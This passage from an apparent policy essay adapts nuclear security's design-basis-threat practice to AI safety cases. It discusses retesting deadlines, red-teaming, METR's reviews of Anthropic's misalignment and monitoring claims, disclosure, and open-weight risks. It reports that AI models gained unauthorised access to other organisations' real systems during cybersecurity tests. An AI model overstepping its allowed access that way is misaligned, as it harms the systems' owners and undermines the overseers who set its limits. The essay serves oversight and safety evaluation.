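The deadline for that retest should depend on how much protection the interim measures give. If they make the attack four times as expensive, the assessors' lowest estimate rises from $2 million to $8 million, which is 2.4 times what the richest assumed attacker can spend. That margin would last about four months if attack costs fell 13-fold a year and six and a half if they fell fivefold. A cautious company would choose four months and set the deadline in September. The fourfold figure is an estimate, so testers should check it early.

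The company also has to decide in advance what happens if it misses the date. DOE's sites kept operating when their upgrades ran late. The company's board could adopt a rule today that the riskiest abilities switch off in September unless the model has passed. A manager who wanted to keep them on would then have to approve an exception rather than let the deadline slip.

### The retest

For the retest, the company should give testers the new assumed budget, current jailbreaks and the best AI tools a real attacker could obtain. Repeating January's attacks would show only whether the model still resists the attackers assumed in January.

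In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research institute critical of the AI industry, point out that "red-teaming" in cybersecurity means staging an attack to see whether an organisation can detect and respond to it. AI developers use the word for their usual test, which is probing a model for harmful answers. A force-on-force exercise is much closer to the cybersecurity meaning. The invented company needs both to probe the model, to see whether it will give dangerous help, and to stage an attack, to see whether staff would notice the account and close it in time.

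Passing a small test is weak evidence of security. If 50 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be nearly 6 percent, because at that rate all 50 would fail about one time in twenty. METR, the UK institute or a security firm could run the retest. Like a nuclear licensee, the company has a conflict of interest, so it should not choose the testers and write the scenario by itself.

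### METR's reviews and disclosure in layers

The company can't publish everything it learns from the retest, because a list of successful jailbreaks would help attackers. But it could tell the public what kind of attacker it assumes, who last assessed that assumption and when, and whether the conclusion changed. Outside assessors would also see the cost estimates and test results. The company would share the working techniques only with people who needed them.

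METR's reviews of Anthropic show what outsiders can add when much of the evidence is secret. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) assessed Anthropic's argument that misalignment in its models posed a low risk of catastrophe. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and its comments did not change METR's conclusions.

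METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. The reviewers thought the report was far from adequate to rule out misalignment with confidence. After seeing examples left out of the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

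Someone reading only the public report could not have learned this. METR read the withheld examples, whereas the judges in the aircraft lawsuit never saw the NRC's secret studies. The examples lowered METR's opinion of one of the company's safeguards.

METR's main reason for agreeing also resembles the invented company's premise. A model that is safe because it cannot do much may have a more capable successor that is dangerous, just as a model that is safe because attacks are expensive may become dangerous when they get cheaper. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) at least states the threat premise as a separate claim in its argument about misalignment, under the heading "Threat modeling is sufficient". A reviewer can challenge a separate claim directly, and a company could give it its own review date.

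METR's other work shows how much the arrangement can vary.

| METR's work in 2026 | What METR used | What it disclosed about redactions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pilot covering February and March | Information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | Nothing further that was important to its conclusions, except where noted |
| October review on misalignment | Anthropic's internal report | None made |
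| November assessment of AI research at Anthropic | The private report and extensive other internal data | Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The first row comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) and the last from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In November METR saw more evidence but could show readers less of it. It could share its main conclusions about risk, and it listed important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust its judgment as well as its honesty.

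Anthropic said it made the November redactions to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. That may be a good reason, but it differs from keeping a technique away from attackers. The invented company could use the same reason to hide that its premise had failed. Before release, it should therefore commit to a minimum that it will always publish, including the result of each assessment.

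### Where the analogy strains

The interim measures work only while the company controls the model. If it had published the weights in January, nothing it did in April would have changed other people's copies, whereas a nuclear licensee can still add a fence to an old plant. The premise for an open-weight release therefore has to hold for as long as the model remains useful to attackers. Holding for two years requires a 169-fold margin if costs fall 13-fold a year, or a 25-fold margin if they fall fivefold a year. Some open releases could still meet this requirement, particularly if other widely available models would soon give attackers the same help.

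Guards at a nuclear site can treat anyone who climbs the fence as an intruder, but an AI developer lets the public use its system, so misusers are also customers, and their questions may look like a student's. Misusers can also easily make repeated attempts. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, 1,000 independent attempts have a 63 percent chance of at least one success. But developers also get evidence that nuclear regulators never had. They can count the attempts they detect, though not the ones they miss, and see whether the detected attempts are becoming more skilful.

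Attackers can use the same AI technology as the company they are attacking. A stronger model may help them get around the safeguards on an older one, whereas a stronger fence at a nuclear site does not help intruders. A developer should therefore recheck the safety cases of its released models whenever it or a competitor releases a better one. Defenders can use the better model too, but assessors should not assume that the two effects cancel out.

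An AI model can also act like an insider. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the setup gave them access. They were quite unlike a disloyal employee who knows what the target is, but the systems' owners still suffered an intrusion that defences against thieves and misusers would not have prevented. The invented company's $10 million premise does not cover this case either, because a model that is already inside does not need a budget.

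Anthropic's search for these incidents also shows the value of outside scrutiny. It first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It came across the transcripts containing the fourth, from January 2026, while gathering material to share with METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

The largest difference is legal. The NRC could change the assumed attacker with an order that bound every operating plant, but no US regulator can order a developer to protect a released model against a stronger attacker. The European Commission comes closest, because the EU's AI Act lets it restrict a model's access to the market. But it has no official description of the attackers a model must withstand, so it would have to argue about the threat and the remedy at the same time.

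A draft federal bill from Anthropic that leaked in 2026 might not have filled the gap in the United States. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin's complaint that the bill seemed to set an "enormously high bar" for the government to block a company from developing or deploying a model. The bill would also have overridden significant parts of state law. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the matter better. Without a regulator, the invented company decides whether to follow any of the seven steps, and a competitor that ignores them may gain customers.

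### The argument over borrowing from nuclear practice

Khlaaf and Myers West want AI developers to follow older engineering practice more closely, and accuse developers of borrowing its vocabulary without its substance. In their account, society first decides how much risk it will accept, and engineers then use a safety case to show that a particular system, in a particular use, stays within that limit. For nuclear power, the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. He thought that in a democracy, technical experts should measure the risk and leave the decision about accepting it to others.

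Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies have blurred this order. Google DeepMind's framework, for example, described using a safety case to set a target, when its purpose is to show that a system meets one. Other companies promise that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe" without defining the term or giving a probability. Khlaaf and Myers West write that such redefinitions "hollow out assurance methodologies" and can mislead officials into approving systems that only look safe.

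The same criticism applies to the invented company. Its $10 million figure is the cost of an attack, not a measure of how much risk the public accepts, and the company chose both the figure and the margin. If it published the premise, others could challenge those choices, but the company would still make them.

The standard that Khlaaf and Myers West defend, however, comes mainly from nuclear safety, where engineers have failure rates for equipment. Nuclear security has never publicly met that standard, since the NRC publishes neither a probability of attack nor a numerical pass mark. A cost estimate that outsiders can test would be more open than the NRC's practice, though it still wouldn't be a risk limit. Nuclear security does have an agency with legal authority to decide which attacker facilities must defend against, and on that point their criticism of AI companies holds.

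They also object to comparing competition in AI with the nuclear arms race, partly because AI is not itself a weapon. That objection is sound, but it does not count against the DBT procedure, which regulators developed to protect civilian plants.

Aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements, and Khlaaf and Myers West argue that the safety of a general-purpose model must also be judged in a specific context. This objection is harder to answer, because a nuclear plant has a known layout and a few outcomes that its guards must prevent, while people can put a general model to uses its developer never considered. The seven steps are manageable for the invented company because its safety case covers one harm. A real developer would need a separate premise for each serious harm, and some premises would go out of date much sooner than others.
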